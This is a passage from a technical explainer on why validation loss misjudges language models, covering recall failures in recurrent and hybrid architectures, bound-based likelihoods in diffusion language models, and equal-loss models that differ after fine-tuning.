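Each token adds its value to the table under its key, and the entries interfere. Suppose the table holds two pairs, with keys of length 1, and the query equals the first key. The layer returns $v_1 + (k_1 \cdot k_2)\,v_2$, which is the right value plus some of the wrong one. The error disappears only if the keys are perpendicular, and a table with 64 columns can hold at most 64 perpendicular keys. Entries also fade, and if $\gamma$ stays at 0.99, an entry from 500 tokens ago has 0.7% of its original strength. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, clears a key's old value before writing a new one, but its table is no larger.

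Hybrid models place some attention layers among layers that use less compute. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examines three released examples. Qwen3.5 4B has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, and Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine Mamba-2 layers for each one. RecurrentGemma 2B has two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and its attention covers only the last 2,048 tokens.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit that applies to every model with a fixed-size state, however it updates that state. Suppose a model has to copy a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$. Once it has read the string, what it writes depends only on its state, so a state with $M$ possible settings can produce at most $M$ different copies. There are $D^L$ possible strings, and therefore

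$$\text{probability of an error} \geq 1 - \frac{M}{D^L}.$$

Reliably copying a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $D$ needs about $L \log_2 D$ bits of state. A two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings by finding an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and repeating whatever came next. Its width needs to grow only logarithmically with the string's length.

The limit is loose. A state of a thousand 32-bit numbers could store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and real models have much larger states. Only experiments can show whether models learn to use that space.

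### How an average hides poor recall

Suppose 2% of tokens require recall. One model gives them a probability of 0.9, another gives them 0.3, and the two predict everything else equally well. Their average losses differ by

$$0.02 \times (\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.3) = 0.022 \text{ nats}.$$

This difference in loss is about as large as the variation between random seeds in Kaplan's experiments. On Kaplan's curve, at a loss of 3 nats, the weaker model could close the gap with 10% more parameters. But if the models had to reproduce a ten-token serial number, with 90% and 30% chances of getting each token right, the stronger model would succeed 35% of the time and the weaker about six times in a million.

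Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found much the same in real text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, and compared attention with gated convolutions, which mix tokens using filters that don't depend on the text. They identified tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the passage but rare in training, such as "Rice" when "Tim Rice" appears a second time. These made up 6.4% of tokens. The table gives losses in nats for models with about 360 million parameters.

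| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| H3 | 2.34 | 1.57 | 2.40 |

The attention model typically gave a recall token a probability of 51%, and RWKV gave it 26%. RWKV was slightly better on all other tokens, so the overall gap in loss was only about 0.04 nats. More parameters didn't fix the recall problem, since a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on recall tokens than an attention model with 70 million.

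Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the average gap between the architectures to recall tokens. Some of their shares for individual models look too high. They give 98% for the Hyena model in the table, but its published perplexities imply between 65% and 80%, depending on the calculation. Even 65% is a large share, since only one token in sixteen is a recall token.

Earlier synthetic tests did not reveal the weakness. Each input required one recall, from a vocabulary of under 50 tokens, and gated convolutions scored perfectly. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, and a gated convolution has to become wider to handle them as the text gets longer. Adding a little input-dependent attention closed up to 97.4% of the gap.

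### Phone books at larger scale

What Mamba keeps depends on the text, so the case against fixed filters doesn't apply to it. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokeniser, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at the same size.

In one test, each model had to find a phone number in a list of names and numbers. Once the list had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia transformer beat the largest Mamba model. Pythia was also far better at copying passages of web text. When the words were shuffled, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba model could not copy any 300-token passage. On SQuAD, the two architectures did about equally well with short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

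In a separate experiment, small models trained from scratch had to output the tokens that followed a given phrase in a text. On long inputs, Mamba did badly when the phrase came after the text but perfectly when it came first, because it could then ignore the irrelevant text. This suggests that the problem was memory rather than a general difficulty with copying.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, run at NVIDIA, of models with about 8 billion parameters trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same settings. The hybrid model had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only four attention layers. RULER, in the table, is a set of synthetic tests that require a model to find or combine details scattered through a long text.

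| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard tests | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| RULER, 4,096 tokens | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| Hardest RULER search for one detail | 58.0 | 5.5 | 96.0 |
| Nine tasks on real long documents | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

Mamba-2 did better than the transformer on the standard tests but far worse on RULER. It also failed to look up numbers in phone books longer than about 1,000 tokens, whereas the transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, its training sequence length. Pure Mamba models often got several digits of a number right, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

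This Mamba-2 model had not learned to store and retrieve text exactly, although its state had ample capacity. From the published dimensions, the state contains about 59 million numbers. Even if each number held only one bit, the state could in principle store 3 million tokens.

On MMLU, a weakness in recall can look like a lack of knowledge. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 only 29.2% in the usual format, where the model sees four answers and gives the letter of one. When the models were scored on the probabilities of the answers themselves, without the list, the transformer got 39.2% and Mamba-2 38.2%. Mamba-2 had learned about as much as the transformer but couldn't connect an answer to its letter. More training almost closed the gap on MMLU, but not on the phone-book task.

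This comparison matched the models on size and training data, not on loss. Its result is compatible with the near-identical loss-to-loss curves of Llama and Mamba, which were measured on short passages and standard multiple-choice tests.

### A loss for distant context

Most tokens in a long document depend on nearby text, so low validation loss on long documents doesn't by itself show that a model can use distant context. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, with a context window of only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity similar to that of models built for much longer texts.

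Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed a measure called LongPPL, which is perplexity on selected tokens only. A strong reference model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text ($p_{\text{full}}$) and once from the last 4,096 tokens ($p_{\text{short}}$). A token counts if

$$\ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{short}} > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln p_{\text{full}} > -2.$$

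The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times more probable. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the full text, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even then. On a lookup test called LongEval, where the researchers knew which tokens held the answer, the two measures together identified those tokens with 98.2% accuracy.

They then computed LongPPL on 50 government reports for a range of models and compared it with scores on three sets of long-context tasks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1.

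| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Ordinary perplexity was useless here, and on two of the three it even pointed slightly the wrong way.

LongPPL also scales predictably. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to 100 training runs of models with up to 245 million non-embedding parameters. The law predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for models with 821 million parameters to within 2% on average. Its fitted floor is negative, which is impossible for a loss, so the law must eventually fail.

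LongPPL is biased towards transformers, which matters when comparing architectures. All the reference models Fang and colleagues tried were transformers, so it selects tokens that a transformer can predict from distant text. Another architecture might make good use of different information without improving its LongPPL score.

LongPPL isn't a general replacement for perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing short chains of reasoning and found correlations of about 0.6 for LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) agrees that averaging is a problem but argues that perplexity also favours less confident models, which selecting tokens doesn't fix.

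### Seven designs with nearly the same loss

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, from June 2026, used both ordinary loss and LongPPL to compare seven designs. One was a transformer with full attention throughout. The other six alternated full attention with a more efficient layer. Three of these used sliding windows, of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The other three used Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Lightning Attention, a linear attention whose table fades at a fixed rate. The researchers trained each design at four sizes, on sequences of 16,384 tokens, and fitted separate scaling laws to the two measures.

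Despite their nearly equal ordinary loss, the designs differed widely in LongPPL early in training, with the 2,048-token window clearly worst, before they converged.

Ordinary validation loss could hardly have detected the gaps. The validation texts, from C4, averaged 498 tokens, so few contained any distant context. Even in the government reports used for LongPPL, only 78 of the 13,317 tokens in an average report (0.6%) met the conditions. Doubling a model's perplexity on those tokens would raise its average loss by only 0.004 nats.

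The convergence is less certain than it looks in the plots. The researchers compared the curves at 477 million parameters, but at that size they had trained only two of the seven designs, each on at most 200 tokens per parameter. Every hybrid also had full attention in half its layers, so the result doesn't imply that a pure Mamba model would catch up.

These hybrids seem to rely mainly on their full-attention layers to use distant context. Restricting those layers to about 2,048 tokens at test time raised LongPPL sharply, while restricting the efficient-attention layers hardly changed it. This helps explain why the hybrid with the largest window did worst. The window already covered most of the useful context, so training gave the full-attention layers little pressure to retrieve information from further back, and they learned to do so later. The researchers call this "Large-Window Laziness".

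They also improved long-context performance without changing the cheap layers at all. In the hybrid with 128-token windows, they removed the position information from the full-attention layers. Validation loss barely moved, but RULER scores rose:

| Model, trained on about 100 billion tokens | Short tests, 0.22B parameters | RULER, 0.22B | Short tests, 0.66B | RULER, 0.66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
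| Full attention | 38.1 | 25.1 | 40.5 | 47.2 |
| 128-token windows | 38.0 | 35.3 | 41.3 | 46.1 |
| The same, without position information | 37.9 | 44.8 | 41.3 | 52.9 |

The hybrid led full attention by ten points at the smaller size but had no lead at the larger one, so comparing them at only one size could easily have led to the wrong choice.

### What hybrids repair

*Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on linear-attention hybrids. It lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron-3-Ultra among the current models with hybrid designs. Its experiments included hybrids with 400 million parameters and three recurrent layers for each attention layer. The recurrent layers were either Gated DeltaNet or the older gated linear attention (GLA). The staged version of training kept the recurrent layers' parameters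 fixed at the start so that the attention layers could learn to retrieve information first.

| Recurrent layer | Training | Loss | Common sense | Recall tests | RULER | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Standard | 3.195 | 43.2 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 152.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Staged | 3.162 | 43.9 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 11.8 |
| GLA | Standard | 3.291 | 41.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 32.7 |
| GLA | Staged | 3.211 | 43.2 | 30.1 | 28.5 | 13.3 |

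With standard training, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's loss was almost 0.1 nats lower than the GLA hybrid's, but its RULER score was half as high. Selecting by loss would therefore have favoured the worse model for long texts. Staged training doubled the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's RULER score while lowering its loss by only 0.03 nats, so much of the original gap came from what the attention layers had learned rather than a fixed limit of the architecture. The benefit was smaller in a 1-billion-parameter hybrid with another type of recurrent layer, where RULER rose from 32.8 to 36.0.

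Shen and colleagues think the recurrent and attention layers compete. In a small model that had to copy five digits across a gap of up to 8,192 spaces, the recurrent layers learned the task first, which left little error for the attention layers to learn from. When they froze the recurrent layers, the attention layers' contribution rose immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the June study, in which recurrent layers carried little long-range information. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests that linear attention helps to build the query and full attention does the lookup.

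Training can also narrow the gap for linear attention without hybrids. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested four linear designs on tokens that repeat something from at least 512 tokens earlier. A recall-focused training method cut their loss on these tokens by 0.43 to 0.48 nats. Two then beat a conventionally trained softmax model, and the other two came within 0.08 nats of it. But the same method cut the softmax model's loss by 0.35 nats, and that model still outperformed all four linear designs when trained the same way.

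Hybrids can still do worse than transformers on long-context tasks. When Waleffe and colleagues extended their models' context to 16,384 tokens, the hybrid scored 42.2 and the transformer 48.6 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. On RULER's version of the same test, the hybrid scored 44.0 and the transformer 37.3. The two versions use different irrelevant passages as padding, and the researchers suspect that some of these interfere with the Mamba-2 layers.

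Developers disagree about whether the saving is worth it. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that the company's small hybrids matched full attention on the leaderboards. At larger scale, the hybrids showed clear deficits in multi-step reasoning, which MiniMax had to develop separate metrics to track. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes a later test of a sliding-window hybrid. At 32,000 tokens, the hybrid and the full-attention model both scored 99 on two RULER tasks. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72 on a task that requires finding the most common words in a text.

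## Diffusion language models and likelihoods that are only bounds

Researchers can calculate the exact loss of each model compared so far, from Mamba to looped transformers. They usually can't do this for diffusion language models, so they publish an upper bound, which may be well above the actual loss.

### Filling in hidden tokens

A left-to-right model writes one token at a time, in order. A masked diffusion model starts with a blank in every position. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until no blanks remain. During training, developers hide a random share of the tokens in each passage, from a few to nearly all, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. The network is usually a transformer that can use text on both sides of a blank, so it differs from a left-to-right model mainly in training and generation.

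Diffusion language models are attractive because they can generate text quickly by filling several blanks at once. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, report speeds of thousands of tokens per second. The openly released models they describe include LLaDA, with up to 100 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma Diffusion, with 26 billion. But the model can't use one token to choose another in the same step, so it may produce "she sell" where either "she sells" or "they sell" would fit.

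Uniform-state diffusion replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks. The model starts from random text and can change any token at any step, including one it has already corrected. Gemma Diffusion and the research model Duo both work this way.

### Why the loss is only a bound

A left-to-right model can produce a text in only one order, so its probability for the text is a single product. A masked diffusion model could have filled the blanks in any order, and each order gives the text a different probability. Ten tokens already have 3.6 million orders. If the model chooses the order $\sigma$ at random, one token at a time, its true probability for a text $x$ is the average over all of them:

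$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[p(x \mid \sigma)\right]$$

Since nobody can compute this average for a long text, researchers average the losses instead of the probabilities. They can estimate that from a random sample of orders, but the result is never lower than the true loss and usually higher:

$$-\ln p(x) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[-\ln p(x \mid \sigma)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability, which makes its negative an upper bound on the loss. In practice, researchers compute the same quantity by hiding each token with probability $t$, for many random values of $t$ between 0 and 1:

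$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\ln p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

Dividing by $t$ compensates for counting only the hidden tokens.

The difference between the bound and the true loss can reverse a comparison. Here are two invented models and a two-token text:

| | Probability, left token first | Probability, right token first | True loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
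| Model A | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 3.22 |
| Model B | 0.045 | 0.045 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

Model A predicts the text better but appears worse, because its probability depends on the order.

Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, measured the slack in the bound for a real diffusion model. The model generates blocks of four tokens from left to right but fills each block in any order. Four tokens have only 24 orders, so the researchers could calculate the exact likelihood by averaging over all of them. On a collection of web text, the bound gave a perplexity of 21.36, the exact calculation gave 18.46, and a comparable left-to-right model had 17.54. The diffusion model was 0.197 nats per token behind by the bound but only 0.051 behind by the exact calculation, so about three quarters of the apparent gap was slack.

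For larger blocks, they derived a lower bound on perplexity from the inequality $\ln a \leq \ln b + (a-b)/b$, which holds for any positive $a$ and $b$. Here $a$ is the true probability and $b$ is an estimate of it. With blocks of 16, the true perplexity was between 18.47 and 19.30, so the left-to-right model was still better. Filling all four tokens of a block in one step raised the model's perplexity to 97.78.

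If the upper bound on a diffusion model's loss is below a left-to-right model's exact loss, the diffusion model predicts the text better, but a higher bound doesn't show that it predicts worse. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports lower validation loss for masked diffusion when text is scarce and both kinds of model train on it many times. If the diffusion losses are bounds, as is usual, the true advantage is at least as large as the published one.

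### The 16-fold gap and Duo's mathematics score

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as a left-to-right model to reach the same validation loss, though this compares a bound on the diffusion model's loss with the left-to-right model's exact loss. The researchers called the gap relatively small, but others have often quoted it as a reason not to train diffusion models from scratch.

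In February 2026, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* and added two other kinds of diffusion model, Duo and Eso-LM. Eso-LM is a masked model that attends only to tokens it has already filled in, which lets it reuse earlier computation. They reproduced the 16-fold gap for the masked model, MDLM, and reduced it to 14-fold by leaving out the $1/t$ weight during training. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens. For GSM8K, they fine-tuned all four on 385,000 example problems.

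| Model | Compute needed to match left-to-right loss | Average of six multiple-choice tests | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1× | 56.9% | 62.9% |
| Masked (MDLM) | 14× | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| Uniform-state (Duo) | 23× | 47.1% | 65.8% |
| Eso-LM | 32× | 41.1% | 33.4% |

Duo had worse perplexity than the left-to-right model and MDLM but solved more of the 1,319 mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set than either. With a test set of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so Duo's lead over the left-to-right model is weak evidence of a real difference. Its seven-point lead over MDLM is much harder to attribute to chance. All the models wrote their answers one token at a time from left to right, so parallel generation did not affect the result.

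The left-to-right model scored highest on all six multiple-choice tests, which were run without fine-tuning. Eso-LM had the worst perplexity and the worst scores throughout. Duo's mathematics score is therefore the main exception to a fairly regular pattern.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead across families. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) supports the first claim. In its experiments, average accuracy generally improved as perplexity fell, although the best diffusion model had trained on only half as much text as some of the others.

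Part of the trouble across families is that their bounds have different amounts of slack. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, write the relationship as

$$\text{bound} - \text{true loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

where $z$ is the series of partly corrupted texts that leads to the finished text $x$. The right-hand side measures how far the paths used in the calculation ($q$) differ from those by which the model would really have reached that text ($p$). Blanks and random tokens produce different paths, so Duo's 23-fold gap and MDLM's 14-fold gap may contain different amounts of slack.

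The ranking of the families is also unsettled. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no clear advantage for either blanks or random tokens at scale, and tested its predictions with models of up to 10 billion parameters. *MDM-Prime-v2* (2026) reports that a masked model with 1.1 billion parameters beat left-to-right models on average across eight benchmarks.

### An exact loss for a stated rule

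Most large masked diffusion models don't fill blanks in a random order. They follow a fixed rule, such as filling the position where the model is most confident. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, a method that first appeared in March 2026, showed that this makes an exact calculation possible. Under a fixed rule, only one order can lead to a given text, and every other order has probability zero. The calculation replays that order:

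1. Start with every position blank and run the model.
2. Apply the rule to choose the next position.
3. Record the probability the model gave to the true token there, then reveal that token.
4. Repeat until no blanks remain, and add up the negative logarithms.

The rule uses only tokens already revealed, so it can't leak the answer.

Turok and colleagues applied this to the original models behind the 16-fold gap, using a left-to-right rule. At $10^{20}$ training operations, the left-to-right model's loss was 2.436 nats per token. The masked model's loss fell from 2.897 with the bound to 2.825 with the exact calculation, and the compute gap fell from 15.9-fold to 9.4-fold. Loss falls very slowly with compute, so a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. The fitted curve also became slightly steeper, with its exponent rising from 0.0626 to 0.0661. To calculate the gap,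 they had to extend the masked model's curve to about ten times the compute of its largest run, so the exact multiple is less certain than the decrease in loss.

The bound also affected task scores, because researchers used it to rank the options in multiple-choice tests. LLaDA with 8 billion parameters averaged 54.3% on six tests with the bound, 56.8% with the exact loss under the most-confident-first rule, and 58.5% with the exact loss under the left-to-right rule. The researchers chose tests with long answers, where the order matters most. Slack in the bound may also have lowered the diffusion models' scores on Sahoo's multiple-choice tests, but it probably doesn't explain the full ten-point gap between them and the left-to-right model.

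The ELBO bounds the loss of a model that fills blanks in random order, whereas DUEL computes the loss of the same network when a fixed rule determines the order. For what appears to be the same released model with blocks of four, Ivanov's exact perplexity under random order was 18.46, while Turok's under the most-confident-first rule was 19.73. Averaging over many orders can therefore give a lower loss than following one, even though developers avoid random order because it produces worse text. A published DUEL loss is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

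### How much of the gap is measurement?

In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to re-examine the 16-fold figure. They used the most-confident-first rule for their exact losses. They found the least compute the left-to-right model needed to match each diffusion model, which avoided extending the diffusion curves.

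| Diffusion model | Measure | Compute gap at $10^{20}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage at once | Bound | 17.8× |
| Whole passage at once | Exact loss | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | Exact loss | 9.6× |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | Exact loss | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | Exact loss | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | Exact loss | 3.0× |

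The measurement accounts only for the fall from 17.8 to 12.8, and the other reductions come from building different models. A model with blocks of one token would be a left-to-right model, so it makes sense that smaller blocks narrow the gap. Smaller blocks also leave fewer tokens to generate in parallel, and Wang and colleagues include blocks of four mainly as a reference point.

The predicted differences in loss between models remained accurate at three times the largest compute budget used for fitting. Every model tested at that budget had a loss about 0.025 nats higher than predicted, but the gap between the left-to-right model and the diffusion model with blocks of 16 was 0.262 nats, close to the predicted 0.257.

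Gains in likelihood broadly carried over to tasks. Wang and colleagues compared five designs by average accuracy on eight benchmarks. At the three largest budgets, ranking the designs by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by loss. At the two smallest, the orders differed only within noise. This is reassuring about exact losses, but the test was easy because the losses were far apart, ranging from about 2.38 to 2.78 nats at the largest of these budgets by the fitted laws. The comparison also included no uniform-state model and no fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict the result for Duo.

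### What could explain Duo's score

Duo's true loss may be so far below its bound that its mathematics score is unsurprising. Or Duo may in fact predict text worse than the left-to-right model and still learn more mathematics from fine-tuning. DUEL can't show which explanation is right, because a uniform-state model can keep changing its tokens, so there is no single order to replay.

Calculating a diffusion model's likelihood more accurately can fix the problem of comparing a bound with an exact loss, but models with the same exact loss can still differ in ability. The mixture-of-experts, looped and recurrent models in earlier comparisons all had exact losses, so the gap between a bound and the true loss can't explain why their abilities differed at similar loss.

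Pynadath and colleagues cite an older argument that likelihood and the quality of generated text can be almost independent. A program that prints gibberish 99% of the time and otherwise samples from a good language model gives every text at least 1% of the probability that the good model gives it. Its total loss on a text is therefore higher by at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. Over 1,024 tokens, that is 0.0045 nats per token, less than the usual variation between training runs, so the program and the good model have practically the same validation loss.

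Rising loss can also be misleading. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes left-to-right models trained on a small corpus for many epochs. Their validation loss began to rise while their multiple-choice scores, which depend only on the options' relative likelihoods, kept improving.

### Why generative perplexity is no substitute

Many diffusion studies instead generate text and measure how well a separate language model predicts it. This generative perplexity needs no bound, but a model can improve it by writing more repetitively. Per token,

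$$\ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, r) + H(g)$$

where $g$ is the distribution of the generated text and $r$ is that of the judging model. The first term measures how far apart they are, and $H(g)$ is the entropy, or variety, of the generated text. Reducing the entropy by 0.1 nats cuts generative perplexity by about 10% even if the text gets no closer to the judge's distribution. Pynadath and colleagues show that small changes to sampling settings can reverse the ranking of three models while the variety of their words still looks normal. They recommend comparing models across a range of settings.

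Researchers often also report the variety of words within each output. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that this measure doesn't detect a model that produces the same varied document every time. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that a generator with only two possible outputs can achieve the best trade-off between the two scores. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that three texts of equal length can exactly reproduce both scores of a whole collection.

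Turok and colleagues compared these measures with the choices of another language model, used as a judge of paired texts produced under different filling rules. For a model with 110 million parameters, generative perplexity matched the judge's choice on one of the seven pairs with a clear winner, and DUEL matched it on all seven. For LLaDA with 8 billion parameters, both measures matched it on all seven. The smaller model produced its most repetitive text when it filled several tokens at a time from left to right. This text had the best generative perplexity, but the judge ranked it worst.

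Sahoo and colleagues used generative perplexity to compare quality at different speeds, and found Duo best at 200 to 400 tokens per second and above 600. Duo's text was slightly less varied than the other models' text, which may account for some of its lead.

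## Models with equal loss but different training, before and after fine-tuning

A transformer can make the same predictions with many different parameter settings, and the training method influences which setting it reaches. If some settings are a better basis for learning new tasks, two models with the same architecture and validation loss can still differ in how useful they are after fine-tuning.

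### Three ways to reach the same loss

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial text to look for models with equal loss but different training. The entropy of natural text is unknown, so they generated text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, which let them work out the lowest possible loss. The sources were a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that each emit words), and the language model OPT, limited to 2,000 common tokens. They trained models to predict masked tokens in this text until the loss stopped falling.

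They then tested the models mainly with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal representations without changing the model. For the grammar text, the classifier had to identify the grammatical category at a given place in a sentence's structure.

Training for longer after the loss had levelled off improved the results. Using a larger model with almost the same loss also improved them, by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. In the third method, the researchers added an adversarial training objective designed to damage performance on the tasks while keeping the loss low. The table compares two transformers with 235 million parameters on the grammar text.

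| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is just the list of correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but did worst on both tasks, so perfect prediction evidently doesn't guarantee representations that a simple classifier can use.

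The adversarial result shows what can happen rather than what usually does, because no developer would use that objective. Developers do ordinarily choose between model sizes, and size mattered at least as much on the grammar text, but its effect was smallest on the OPT text, which is closest to real language. The normally trained model was also within 0.01 nats of the minimum loss, whereas Chinchilla is about 0.15 nats above its minimum, according to the refitted scaling law. Far from the minimum, a difference in training method may matter less than a difference in loss.

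### Flat minima

Two parameter settings with equal loss can differ in how sharply the loss rises around them. Around a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Liu and colleagues measured this flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every parameter. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

The trace was 8.0 for the normally trained model and 19.3 for the adversarially trained one, which scored 5.5 points lower on a third grammar task. Across models of different sizes with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

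Liu and colleagues also proved that training can drift towards flat minima by itself. Each update uses a random sample of text, and even a perfect predictor can't foresee every token, so the updates never die away. At a perfect predictor, the covariance of this random jostling equals the Hessian, which means the parameters get pushed hardest in the directions where the loss curves most. The average effect is a slow movement along the valley floor,

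$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\,\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\right],$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of parameter settings $\theta$ with the lowest possible loss, and $\nabla_{\Gamma}$ is the slope along that set.

The theorem assumes that training starts at a setting with the lowest possible loss and that all such settings form a smooth surface. It describes training in the limit where the learning rate approaches zero and the number of steps grows to match. It covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while the transformers in the experiments used the AdamW optimiser. The theorem is a plausible explanation for the drift, but no real pre-training run meets its conditions.

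The claim that flat minima are better for other tasks is separate, and Liu and colleagues proved it only for a toy language of matching brackets. The evidence elsewhere is correlational. In the toy language, a one-layer transformer can fill in a missing bracket either by counting brackets or by combining many random features. Both solutions predict perfectly, but counting is flatter, and only counting transfers to measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is.

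### When a higher loss gives a better starting point

Developers can change how a model adapts by adjusting weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay, AdamW subtracts $\gamma\lambda\theta$ from the parameters $\theta$ in addition to its ordinary update. Many developers use $\lambda = 0.1$.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in weight decay. They then fine-tuned each model separately on six datasets of questions with written-out reasoning, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and compared the models' average performance.

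| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for validation loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In four of the five cases, a developer who chose by validation loss would have missed the best model for fine-tuning. This is a stronger result than a difference at equal loss, because the better starting point had the higher loss. The exception was the largest model, but only one model of that size was tested, so it is hard to tell whether the conflict disappears with scale. The grid was also coarse, with only the values 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for the over-trained OLMo-2 model.

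Han and colleagues define plasticity as the ability to learn from further training, but they measure it by the final score, which also reflects what the model knew beforehand. The models that did best after fine-tuning were slightly worse at predicting text, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain their lead. Han and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay made internal representations easier for a linear classifier to separate and reduced overfitting to the training text.

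### Longer pre-training and harder fine-tuning

Gadre and colleagues found that over-training lowers the loss predictably. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) examined whether the gain remains after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model trained on 3 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

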